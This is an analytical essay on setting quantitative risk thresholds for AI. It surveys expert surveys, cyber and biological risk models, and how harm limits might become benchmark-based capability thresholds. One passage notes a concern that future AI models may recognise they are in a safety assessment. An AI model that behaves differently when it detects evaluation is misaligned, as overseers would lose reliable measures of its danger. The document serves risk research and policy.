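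With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 100 million annual chance of extinction amounts to an average of 80 deaths a year. The risk to each person is a hundred times lower than the level British nuclear inspectors regard as broadly acceptable. Whether that is strict enough depends mostly on how much worse extinction is than eight billion separate deaths, because it would also prevent all later generations.

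The asteroid comparison leaves out any benefits of AI, because an asteroid has none. Russell does consider benefits elsewhere. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch relays his example that people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown because the benefit is clear and engineers can quantify the safeguards. Russell evidently thinks that developers have not yet shown this for AI.

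Koch contrasts Russell's limit with the odds of about one in ten that some AI executives acknowledge. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) makes a similar comparison, noting that almost nobody would accept such odds from a plane, a drug or a reactor. The one-in-ten figure has no time period attached, so it can't be compared directly with a yearly limit. Spread evenly over 25 years, it would be about 0.4% a year, which is still roughly 400,000 times Russell's limit.

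*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* gives no number for AI, but it argues from other industries that society should tolerate considerably less risk of extinction than of a skyscraper collapsing. It expresses each limit in log odds, the base-10 logarithm of p/(1 − p), so −4 means about 1 in 10,000 and −7 about 1 in 10 million. American structural engineers aim for about −7 a year for a sudden, widespread failure of a hospital, excluding earthquakes and other extraordinary events. The post cites New York's Citicorp Center, a skyscraper with a 1 in 16 chance of collapsing each year, as a risk that proved unacceptable.

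This argument assumes that there is no looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. If there were, delaying AI would carry its own risk of extinction, and comparing AI with a hospital would be misleading. The author is also wary of regulators asking for tiny probabilities, because companies might make them up. The author would prefer regulators to insist on abundant caution and on risks as low as reasonably practicable.

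Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a workshop at Oxford, propose sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm instead of setting a single limit. Developers would do the sorting, and each tier would require certain safeguards. In their example, society might accept an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm or a 1% chance of a serious one, but reject a 95% chance of the first or a 5% chance of the second. These percentages illustrate how tiers could work and are not proposed limits. The real boundaries would depend on how much risk society will tolerate. Participants thought that benefits might justify some increases in risk, but that researchers must learn to measure them better before weighing them against the risks.

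The economist Charles Jones does make it, in a 2024 paper called *The A.I. Dilemma*. In his simplest model, society uses AI for T years and then stops. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a probability δ of extinction. The expected value of the outcome is

e^(−δT) × u(c), with c = c₀ × e^(gT),

where c is consumption per person, c₀ is its starting level and u(c) is how much a life at that level is worth to the person living it. Using AI a little longer makes survivors richer but puts their lives at stake again. Society does best by stopping when

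value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = g/δ.

In the United States the left side is about 6. If AI produces growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the right side is 10, and it is worth going ahead. If the yearly risk were 2%, the right side would be 5, and society should never start.

How long to continue depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines as people get richer. If doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should continue for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and the accumulated risk of extinction is 33%. If the benefit declines faster, as in a standard alternative with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is about 4%. Jones also finds that people should accept much more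 risk if AI would lengthen their lives, because they would then be weighing possible deaths against longer lives.

Even the cautious version allows a risk of 1% a year, a million times Russell's limit. Much of the difference arises because the model assumes spectacular growth and, in its simplest form, leaves out future generations and the option of making AI safer before using it. The model also gives answers of both 4% and 33%, and which one applies depends on people's preferences. The calculation is useful mainly because it makes these assumptions visible, and anyone who proposes a limit of several per cent should be prepared to defend similar ones.

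### What 272 experts expect

Someone must also estimate how much risk there is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries to estimate 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the spread of answers and the reasons others gave, and may then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

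For each risk in their own area, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once assuming that these bodies would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

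Without new safeguards, the average probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5%, and for weapons and cyberattacks, at 21%. With pragmatic safeguards, both fell to 12%, but five risks remained above 10% and all 24 were at least 5%.

A probability of 10% over five years is about 2.1% a year. That is roughly 2,000 times the level that British inspectors consider unacceptable for a nuclear accident killing 100 people or more, although their limit applies to one site and the survey covers AI everywhere. Saeri and colleagues say many risk frameworks would treat such a probability as intolerable. If the experts are even close to right, AI today could not meet any limit copied from nuclear power or aviation.

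The definition of catastrophe weakens that comparison. At about $10 million per life, a typical figure in American cost-benefit analysis, a million deaths equal $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. An expert could therefore give a high probability while expecting an expensive cyberattack that kills nobody. The 18 risks also include slower harms such as false information, for which the average was 12.8% and the uncertainty range went below 10%.

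The 18 probabilities can't simply be combined. If the risks were independent and each were exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If the same event caused them all, that chance could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined probability, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated.

They also describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who may not be good forecasters, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. The survey still shows that many informed people consider the risk far too high to dismiss, and it shows roughly which dangers concern them most.

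The estimates may be more useful under a "reasonably practicable" rule like Britain's. Under such a rule, evidence that affordable safeguards would nearly halve the largest risks is a reason to adopt them, even if nobody agrees on a tolerable level. This evidence is weak, because the survey described the safeguards in one sentence and experts may have imagined quite different ones.

The survey is less useful to a developer with a particular model to release. Its questions covered AI as a whole, so the estimates can't be divided among companies or compared with a limit on marginal risk. They also didn't cover how the probability would change with a model's capabilities. A company that accepted every estimate would therefore still not know how capable a model could become before it exceeded the company's share of the limit.

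## Modelling the path from a capability to a probability of harm

To estimate how the danger changes as one company's AI models improve, analysts need a risk model of how capabilities lead to harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025), from the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, describes one of the leading methods for building one. Analysts choose scenarios, model each one, estimate the risk without AI, pick benchmarks that indicate what an AI model can do, estimate how those capabilities change the risk, and combine the results.

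The finished risk model supports claims such as "if an AI model scores above a certain level on this benchmark, expected damage will probably exceed $1 billion a year." A company can compare that figure with a limit on harm, or work backwards from the limit to a score.

### Splitting an attack into parts

Murray and colleagues define a scenario by who attacks, whom they attack and how. By combining existing lists of attackers, targets and attack types, they got 560 scenarios for cyberattacks alone. They removed unrealistic ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence targets, and favoured attacks that are already common and that AI seems likely to help with. Common attacks are easier to estimate because there are records of them, but favouring them tends to exclude attacks that only AI makes possible. They think this omission may be justified because they look only 12 months ahead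 and expect novel attacks to make up a fairly small part of the risk in that time.

Each scenario has four factors, which multiply to give the expected harm:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

Modelling the factors separately matters because AI could affect each one differently. It might lead more people to attempt an attack, let each of them try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or increase the harm to the victim.

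The probability of success is usually the hardest part to estimate. Analysts break the attack into steps, all of which must succeed, and multiply the probabilities of the steps. The steps need not be independent, as long as each probability is the chance of completing a step given that the earlier steps succeeded. If an attacker can try two independent routes to the same step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), so routes with chances of 20% and 30% give a combined chance of 44%.

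A small example shows how the parts fit together. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that five criminal groups each make two attempts a year at an attack with four steps, and that their chances at each step are 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%. An attempt then succeeds with a probability of

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01.

The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6% a year. If an AI model raises the chance of success at the second step to 40% and at the third to 30%, the probability per attempt rises to 3%, and the annual chance of at least one success rises to 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%.

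If each success causes $50 million in damage, expected harm triples from $5 million to $15 million a year. If AI also doubled the number of groups and raised the damage per success by half, expected harm would reach $45 million a year, nine times the baseline, even though no single factor more than tripled.

Dividing the steps further makes them easier to match with a benchmark and helps defenders see where an attack is easiest to stop. However, a detailed list always omits some routes that a real attacker might find. Experts may also picture a different attack at each step, and the combined estimate then describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues stop dividing a step when there are good data on how often attackers complete it but not on how they do so.

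### The world without AI

To measure what AI adds, the analysts first estimate each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help. For cyberattacks, they use reports from police, government agencies and security companies, mostly from the two or three years before criminals adopted AI widely.

These records have large gaps. Criminals rarely describe their failures, and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. An analyst may know roughly how many attacks succeeded but not how many people attempted them, and needs both numbers to estimate the success rate. The baseline will also get harder to update. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 specialists, warns that data on attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers start using AI in ways that outsiders cannot see.

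An expert in the relevant field reviews each baseline. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which suggests he read them carefully. But the test covered only one reviewer and could not reveal mistakes that he and the analysts shared. Reviewers who see a finished estimate may also adjust it too little.

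### Benchmarks as key risk indicators

The analysts next need a key risk indicator for each factor, which is a measurement of the AI model that they can use to estimate that factor. The most direct evidence would come from an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. These studies are expensive, and each one covers a model that soon becomes outdated. Murray and colleagues therefore use benchmarks, which are cheap to run on each new model.

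The researchers considered two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people for finding them, and a model must detect, exploit or repair each one. Many of the rejected benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, which have little in common with an attack, or relied on another AI model to mark the answers.

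Neither benchmark tests social engineering, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password, although some of the scenarios depend on it. For those steps, experts must guess a model's skill at deceiving people from its skill at hacking.

### Asking experts what a score means

There are no data on how a model's benchmark score affects a criminal's chances of success, so Murray and colleagues ask experts. They describe a benchmark task and tell the experts to assume it is the hardest one an AI model can solve reliably, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with full access to that model would be to complete a certain step. The experts do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and joining their estimates gives a curve that relates capability to probability.

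The experts follow the IDEA protocol (short for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method that Saeri and colleagues used. They answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. The analysts combine the revised estimates.

Experts give a three-point estimate (a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess) and state how confident they are that the truth lies within their range. Research on the protocol suggests that people are less overconfident when they choose the confidence level themselves than when they have to give a range for a fixed level, such as 90%.

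Completing one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity, and few people do. A model of ransomware attacks on small companies had ten factors and five tasks for each, so every expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them. To save effort, the analysts leave out any step that attackers already complete at least 85% of the time, since AI could not raise that rate much.

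### From many estimates to one range

Multiplying everyone's best guesses would give a misleading answer, because the average of an uncertain quantity can be far from the best guess. Suppose an expert thinks an attack would most likely cost $50 million but could cost anything from $10 million to $300 million. For quantities like this, Murray and colleagues use a curve called the PERT distribution, whose average is

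(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6.

In this example, that gives $85 million, 70% more than the best guess. The example treats the expert's range as certain, but in practice the analysts widen or narrow it to match the expert's confidence. For probabilities, they use the related beta distribution, which only allows values between 0 and 1.

They then combine the curves through Monte Carlo simulation. Each repetition picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's curves and calculates the annual harm. After many repetitions, the results show which levels of harm the experts consider plausible. Drawing every value in a repetition from the same expert preserves any general tendency of theirs to give high or low estimates.

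The spread of results reflects how unsure the experts are about the average harm, not how much harm might vary from year to year. In the earlier example, expected harm with AI was $15 million a year. Even if everyone were certain of that figure, about 74% of years would have no damage, and each of the others would bring a loss of at least $50 million. The average alone cannot show whether a company meets a limit on the probability of a large disaster, because that probability depends on how harm varies from year to year.

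The simulation also leaves out some connections between the factors. For instance, an attack that works more often should attract more attackers, which Murray and colleagues acknowledge they do not measure. Suppose there are two equally likely futures, one with 10 attempts a year at a 1% chance of success and one with 30 attempts at 5%. They would bring 0.1 and 1.5 successes a year, an average of 0.8. Multiplying the average number of attempts (20) by the average chance of success (3%) gives only 0.6.

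### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They measured harm in dollars and compared three levels of AI: none useful to attackers, the best available in October 2025, and a hypothetical model that could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The best models at the time solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the hypothetical model is probably the better guide to the present.

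With 2025 models, expected harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. Phishing by amateurs had the largest relative increase. Expected harm rose significantly further with the hypothetical model. No single factor explained the increases across all scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

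In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected harm fell when attackers used 2025 models. A language model produced these estimates, with the explanation that AI tools of the time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But its ranges also tended to be narrower than the baseline's, which can lower the average by itself. If the range in the earlier example shrank to between $30 million and $100 million, the average damage would fall from $85 million to $55 million while the best guess stayed at $50 million. At least part of the apparent fall in harm is therefore probably due to the narrower ranges.

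Human experts made estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The experts differed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success at each step, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100%. They also disagreed more about the quantities when the benchmark task was harder.

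As a result, the range for total harm was very wide and skewed towards high values. The average was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, so a minority of very high estimates largely determined it. A company that used the median instead would get a much lower estimate of harm from the same nine people.

Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the rest of the group's. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some allowed for the disagreement and others hardly did. Some answers also looked like mistakes. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline value, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

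It is hard to say whether the totals are too high or too low. Murray and colleagues assume attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model and defenders do not respond, which would exaggerate the harm. They also leave out unknown ways for attacks to succeed and do not model extreme losses separately, which would understate it. They advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, which they hope other experts will correct.

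### Language models as estimators

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of a panel. They told it to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists, such as someone companies hire to test their defences, and averaged the estimates only after each simulated specialist had given a full set. One human expert then checked for implausible answers.

In the ransomware scenario, where the language model was compared with people, its estimates of the chance of success at each step were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

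Those differences multiply, so if the language model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each half the human figure, its estimate of total harm would be an eighth as large. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimate of the increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI model, even though its instructions stated that the more capable model could also do all the easier tasks.

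Eight of the nine results depend on a method that disagreed widely with experts in the only scenario where anyone compared them. The experts may have been wrong, since nobody knows the true figures. Jackson and colleagues add that using language models to judge the danger of language models is somewhat circular, especially if future models can recognise that they are taking part in a safety assessment. For now, this approach seems better suited to finding the parts of a risk model that a human panel should examine than to showing that a company has met a limit.

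### Forecasts of biological risk

For biological risk, researchers have also asked people to forecast the final harm directly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong track records to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it.

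In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. If such an epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the increase would mean an average of 1,200 extra deaths a year. The true average would be higher because the question set no upper limit on deaths.

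Direct forecasts are easier to compare with a risk threshold than benchmark scores are, because they include a probability and a severity. They also cover every route to the harm, including ones that nobody has thought to model. But they make it harder to see how experts' reasoning differs. Two experts might both answer 1.5%, one because AI would help more people succeed and the other because it would encourage more people to try, and these effects require different safeguards.

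A conditional forecast may not isolate the effect of AI. A world in which language models match expert virologists by 2028 probably differs in other ways, such as having better AI tools for developing vaccines. Those other changes could explain some of the difference between 0.3% and 1.5%. A limit on marginal risk would need an estimate of how much risk the model adds.

A decade without the harm would be only slight evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%, since the probability of such a decade would be 97% at the lower risk and 86% at the higher.

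Luca Righetti combines the two approaches in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), which draws partly on a forecasting survey. Righetti starts from a hypothetical test result and estimates how much it would raise the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Murray and colleagues describe one such result, in which AI increases the share of science undergraduates who can make a pathogen of a certain complexity by ten percentage points.

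Starting from people's performance removes one uncertain step, since analysts don't have to guess how a benchmark score would affect that performance. The baseline still matters, because an increase of ten percentage points would triple a success rate of 5% but raise a rate of 50% by only a fifth. Analysts must also estimate how many people with the ability would want to cause an epidemic, which they cannot learn from a laboratory study of students.

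Forecasters expect risk to rise less than proportionally with skill. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they considered a randomised trial of how much language models help people with laboratory work. They predicted that an outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. On that forecast, better laboratory skills would leave much of the path to an outbreak unchanged.

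The same exercise provided a rare chance to check some forecasts against a trial's result. Superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, predicted the result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology, which is some reason to include good forecasters on expert panels. After learning the result, most participants slightly lowered their forecasts of an outbreak, and these forecasts moved closer together once participants also saw one another's. This is weaker evidence that the outbreak forecasts were accurate, because predicting a trial's result is a different task from predicting a rare attack, and people can agree on a wrong answer.

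### Bands, networks and budgets

Some researchers avoid precise probabilities. Wisakanto and colleagues, in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), place each harm in a band that spans one or more orders of magnitude. According to Murray and colleagues, they suggest calculating its likelihood as

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused).

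With invented values of 50%, 2% and 10%, the result is 1 in 1,000. Wide bands reflect how little anyone knows, and they can distinguish a risk of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100,000. They are less useful for tracking gradual change. If one band ran from 1% to 10%, the rise from 1% to 3% in the earlier example would stay within it.

Wisakanto and colleagues also search for dangers more systematically, working through a list of a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of affecting the world. This makes them less likely to miss a novel attack, though Murray and colleagues think the method could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

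*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each point is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Murray and colleagues also use one, but mainly to add up the steps of a single attack. Jackson and colleagues would include wider conditions, such as the quality of defences, and update the network as evidence arrives.

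To combine opinion with data, analysts treat an expert's estimate as if it came from a set number of observations. Suppose experts estimate a success rate of 2%, and analysts count this as two successes in 100 attempts. If 50 real attempts then produce five successes, the new estimate is 7 out of 150, or 4.7%. The experts' opinions therefore matter less as data accumulate, which is a clear advantage over a fixed estimate.

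Bayesian networks can become complex, since a quantity with ten yes-or-no influences could need 1,024 separate probabilities, one for each combination. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a basic network cannot show attackers and defenders repeatedly adapting to each other. Someone must supply the probabilities whether analysts use a network or Monte Carlo simulation. Jackson and colleagues argue that networks cope better with scarce data because simulation typically needs historical records. The difference seems smaller than that, since Murray and colleagues ran their simulation largely on expert estimates.

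Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose monitoring a system after release. They define risk as expected harm and divide a total risk budget among the system's training data, hardware and models. Monitoring software predicts the system's behaviour, infers which component might explain any deviation from the prediction, and restricts that component if its estimated risk exceeds its share of the budget.

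Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that the software cannot observe the harm or its probability. It calculates a risk rating instead, and their guarantees about the true risk hold only if the ratings are well calibrated. A company could check the calibration against experience for frequent, minor failures, but for a catastrophe that has never happened it would face the same shortage of data as before. CENTRY may help a company notice that a system has started to behave differently, but the company would still need another way to estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

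### Which links rest on data

Jackson and colleagues divide the evidence for risk models into experiments, historical records and expert judgement. The table applies this division to the cyber models.

| Part of the risk model | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers, attempts and success rates without AI | Historical records, with expert review | Failed and undetected attacks leave few traces |
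| Damage per attack | Historical records, with expert review | Sources disagree, and extreme losses are rare |
| What the AI model can do | Benchmarks | Tasks are simpler than real attacks and omit some skills |
| How that ability changes each factor | Expert judgement | Almost no measurements to check it against |
| How the factors affect one another | Mostly simplifying assumptions | AI may improve many steps at once |
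| How much of the total risk the scenarios cover | Judgement | Nobody has a complete list of scenarios |

The fourth row matters most for a capability threshold because it connects the capability to the harm. It corresponds to the NRC's 0.03 chance of death. White could check that number against a detailed study of a real plant, but someone who doubts the ransomware panel's answers can usually only offer a different opinion.

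The fifth row is hard to improve even in principle. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so the factors tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues point out that five quantities form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten form 45. A more detailed risk model can therefore be less reliable, because analysts must guess at more relationships than the data can support.

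Experiments could replace some of the judgement. Analysts could publish a predicted range before an uplift study and see whether the result falls within it. Security companies could also check Murray and colleagues' prediction that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, ransomware groups of a certain skill should launch noticeably more attacks each. Even a clear rise would be hard to interpret, since AI models, criminals and defences are all changing at the same time.

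Until such checks exist, analysts can use sensitivity analysis to find out which guesses most affect the result. They change one input at a time and see how much the result changes. If doubling the number of attackers hardly changes it, they don't need to spend months refining that number. But this only tests how the model responds to its inputs, not whether the model is correct.

Specialists at the workshop thought many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound can show that a company has exceeded a limit, but not that it has stayed within one. The SaferAI estimates may not be reliable lower bounds, because they assume unrestricted access and passive defenders.

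Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. They note that the models can disagree about the amount of harm and still agree about which safeguard would reduce it most. That agreement would be enough to choose a safeguard, but checking whether a risk is below a threshold requires an estimate of the amount. If expected damage is $1 billion a year in one model and $20 billion in another, a company with a limit of $5 billion a year meets it only under the first model.

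## Deriving a capability threshold from a harm limit: cyber, biology and AI research

To turn a limit on harm into a capability threshold, analysts run a risk model backwards. In the earlier invented example, criminals made ten attempts a year at an attack, each with a 1% chance of success, so the annual chance of at least one success was 9.6%. Suppose that a regulator lets an AI model add five percentage points, for a total of 14.6%. The highest tolerable chance of success per attempt, p, is then the solution of

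1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.146,

which is about 1.6%.

The company still has to convert this limit on what criminals achieve with the model into a limit on the model itself. The attack had four steps, with success rates of 50%, 20%, 20% and 50%. If the model helps only with the second step, the limit allows that step's success rate to rise from 20% to about 31%. The company can then use the experts' curve relating benchmark tasks to success rates to find the task that corresponds to 31%, and set its threshold there.

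The permitted chance of success depends heavily on the number of attempts. If criminals make only 3 attempts a year, it is about 2.7%, and their chance at the second step may rise to 55%. If they make 30, the figures are about 1.2% and 25%. The company could therefore use the same limit to defend choosing a task that gives criminals a 25% chance at the second step or one that gives them 55%. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often neglecting outside factors such as who is attacking and how often.

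A model may also encourage more attempts. If attempts rose from 10 to 15 a year, the success rate could rise only from 1% to 1.04% before the total reached 14.6%. The limit applies to the combined effect of everything the model does, so analysts can derive a threshold for one ability only by making assumptions about the others.

### A dollar figure for cyberattacks

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to find minimum thresholds that outsiders could check and that would apply to every company. For cyberattacks they adapted the six-step method of Murray and colleagues. They divide cybercrime into types of attack, or pathways, and calculate for each one

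expected harm per year = attempts × probability of success × harm per success.

For each pathway, they subtract the harm that it would cause without AI, then add up the differences. The total is the harm a model adds when anyone can use it through the developer's servers. They multiply this total by an exposure factor for the release condition, which is 1 for this kind of public access, higher for freely downloadable weights and lower for restricted access.

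The calculation starts with an estimate of what cybercrime costs without AI. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Businesses and individuals each lose about $200 billion, and spending on prevention adds another $100 billion.

The business figure starts from a British government survey, which found that 43% of businesses had suffered a breach or attack in the past year and 16% of those had suffered real harm. The worst incident cost the harmed businesses £8,260 on average, or about $726 per business when averaged across all businesses in the country. Lukosiute and colleagues tripled this to allow for other incidents, multiplied it by 1.4 million businesses, and scaled the result up to include the public sector and then the world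 economy.

The figure for individuals comes from a 2020 survey of about 10,000 Americans that covered six crimes. Lukosiute and colleagues assumed these six make up 30% of cybercrime against individuals. They also report that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Using 14% would more than double the estimated losses to individuals, to about $440 billion.

Anterola and colleagues split the $500 billion among ten pathways, from phishing by amateurs to attacks on critical infrastructure by states. They then estimated what would change if the public could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first offered only to vetted organisations. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI, a tenth of which succeed and cost the victim $10,000 each. The model adds 20% more attempts, of which 12% succeed:

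16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year.

The ten pathways together come to $67.9 billion a year.

This total counts only the extra attempts. It leaves out any help the model gives criminals who were already phishing, although they could presumably use it too. In six pathways, the extra attempts succeed more often than the existing ones. If the existing attempts in those pathways improved to match, the total would be about $164 billion.

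### What restricted access would have to achieve

A limit of $1 billion a year requires exposure of no more than 1/67.9, or about 1.5% of public access. For a limit of $500 million, the figure is 0.74%. Anterola and colleagues estimated the harm under five release conditions:

| Release condition | Exposure compared with public access | Added harm per year | Range, if the baseline is $100 billion to $1 trillion |
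|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45–0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001–0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Only the last two rows meet the $1 billion limit. However, the researchers guessed the exposure factors themselves, and they describe the required reductions as targets for an audit rather than evidence that any company achieves them.

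Each factor has five parts. Four are multiplied together: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, and how often they escape detection. The fifth, leakage, covers routes such as stolen weights and is added to their product. A company that vetted its customers perfectly would therefore still exceed $1 billion if leakage alone preserved 2% of public exposure.

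Vetting must also work very well against ordinary criminals, who account for most of the estimated harm. The $0.32 billion estimate for vetted customers assumes that the least skilled attackers keep 0.1% of their exposure and the next group 0.5%. If both groups kept 2%, the total would rise to about $1.2 billion.

### How much the $67.9 billion can support

The finding that harm from public access exceeds $1 billion a year is robust, and it holds at both ends of the range for the baseline. The main estimate leaves out defensive uses of AI, so Anterola and colleagues also tried cancelling some of the harm from phishing and other common crimes, where they think defenders benefit most. Cancelling a quarter, half or three-quarters of that harm lowers the total to $55.5 billion, $43.1 billion or $30.7 billion. Cancelling all of it leaves about $18 billion.

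But the finding is robust mainly because the $1 billion limit is only 0.2% of the $500 billion baseline. A model would exceed the limit even if it increased phishing attempts by 0.3% instead of 20%, and other attacks in proportion. Better translation software might have the same effect, so a regulator can't use a limit this low to tell dangerous AI models from ordinary useful technology.

Lukosiute and colleagues calculated the same percentages but warn that global totals are too uncertain to set thresholds or detect AI's effect. They would rather have analysts track a representative set of crimes and collect signs that criminals are using AI, such as AI-generated code in malicious software. A standing panel would then judge whether damage from any type of crime had risen by, say, 20%.

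The $1 billion figure comes from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, and refers to property damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. Only two of the ten pathways involve incidents that cost more than $1 billion each. With the inputs Anterola and colleagues chose, AI would add one such successful attack about every 380 years, costing an average of roughly $10 million a year. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the legal figure as a rough reference, but the mismatch changes the answer by a factor of several thousand.

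Those two pathways also look unrealistic even before accounting for AI. One of them implies slightly more than one successful $10 billion attack a year. Yet *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that NotPetya, a 2017 attack that was plausibly one of the two most damaging ever, cost about $10 billion.

The ransomware figures also seem too high. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that victims worldwide paid $813 million in ransoms in 2024. In its model of attacks on small companies, the total damage is about five times the ransom. Applied to all ransoms, that ratio would put global damage at around $4 billion a year. In Anterola and colleagues' baseline, the two pathways that include ransomware add up to $155 billion. Unreported payments and other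 crimes in the same pathways could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the inputs so that the ten pathways would add up to $500 billion, which means that an overestimate in one pathway can hide an underestimate in another. They also multiplied single values, although the method they adapted recommends simulating the uncertainty. Their model shows which numbers an auditor would need, but its dollar figures are not yet good enough to decide whether a company has met a limit.

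### A cyber threshold that does not depend on harm

Anterola and colleagues still propose a minimum threshold. A company would have to add safeguards once its model completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network. Testers would fix the number of tries in advance and give the model 100 million tokens (small chunks of text) for each try. The budget matters because models get further with more tokens. The rule refers to a confidence bound, but one success is enough to satisfy it.

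No model completed the simulation before 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps and never finished in ten tries. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished twice in ten tries and Mythos Preview six times.

The harm estimate barely depends on this test. Anterola and colleagues use the completion rate as the probability of success in two of the ten pathways, and their inputs give

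added harm per year = $49.9 billion + $30 billion × completion rate.

A model that never finished the simulation would add $49.9 billion in harm if it helped with phishing and other common crimes as much as Mythos Preview does. A company with a harm limit of $1 billion would therefore need a threshold much lower than the first completion. With a limit of $100 billion, it would need no threshold on this test, because even a model that finished every time would add only $79.9 billion.

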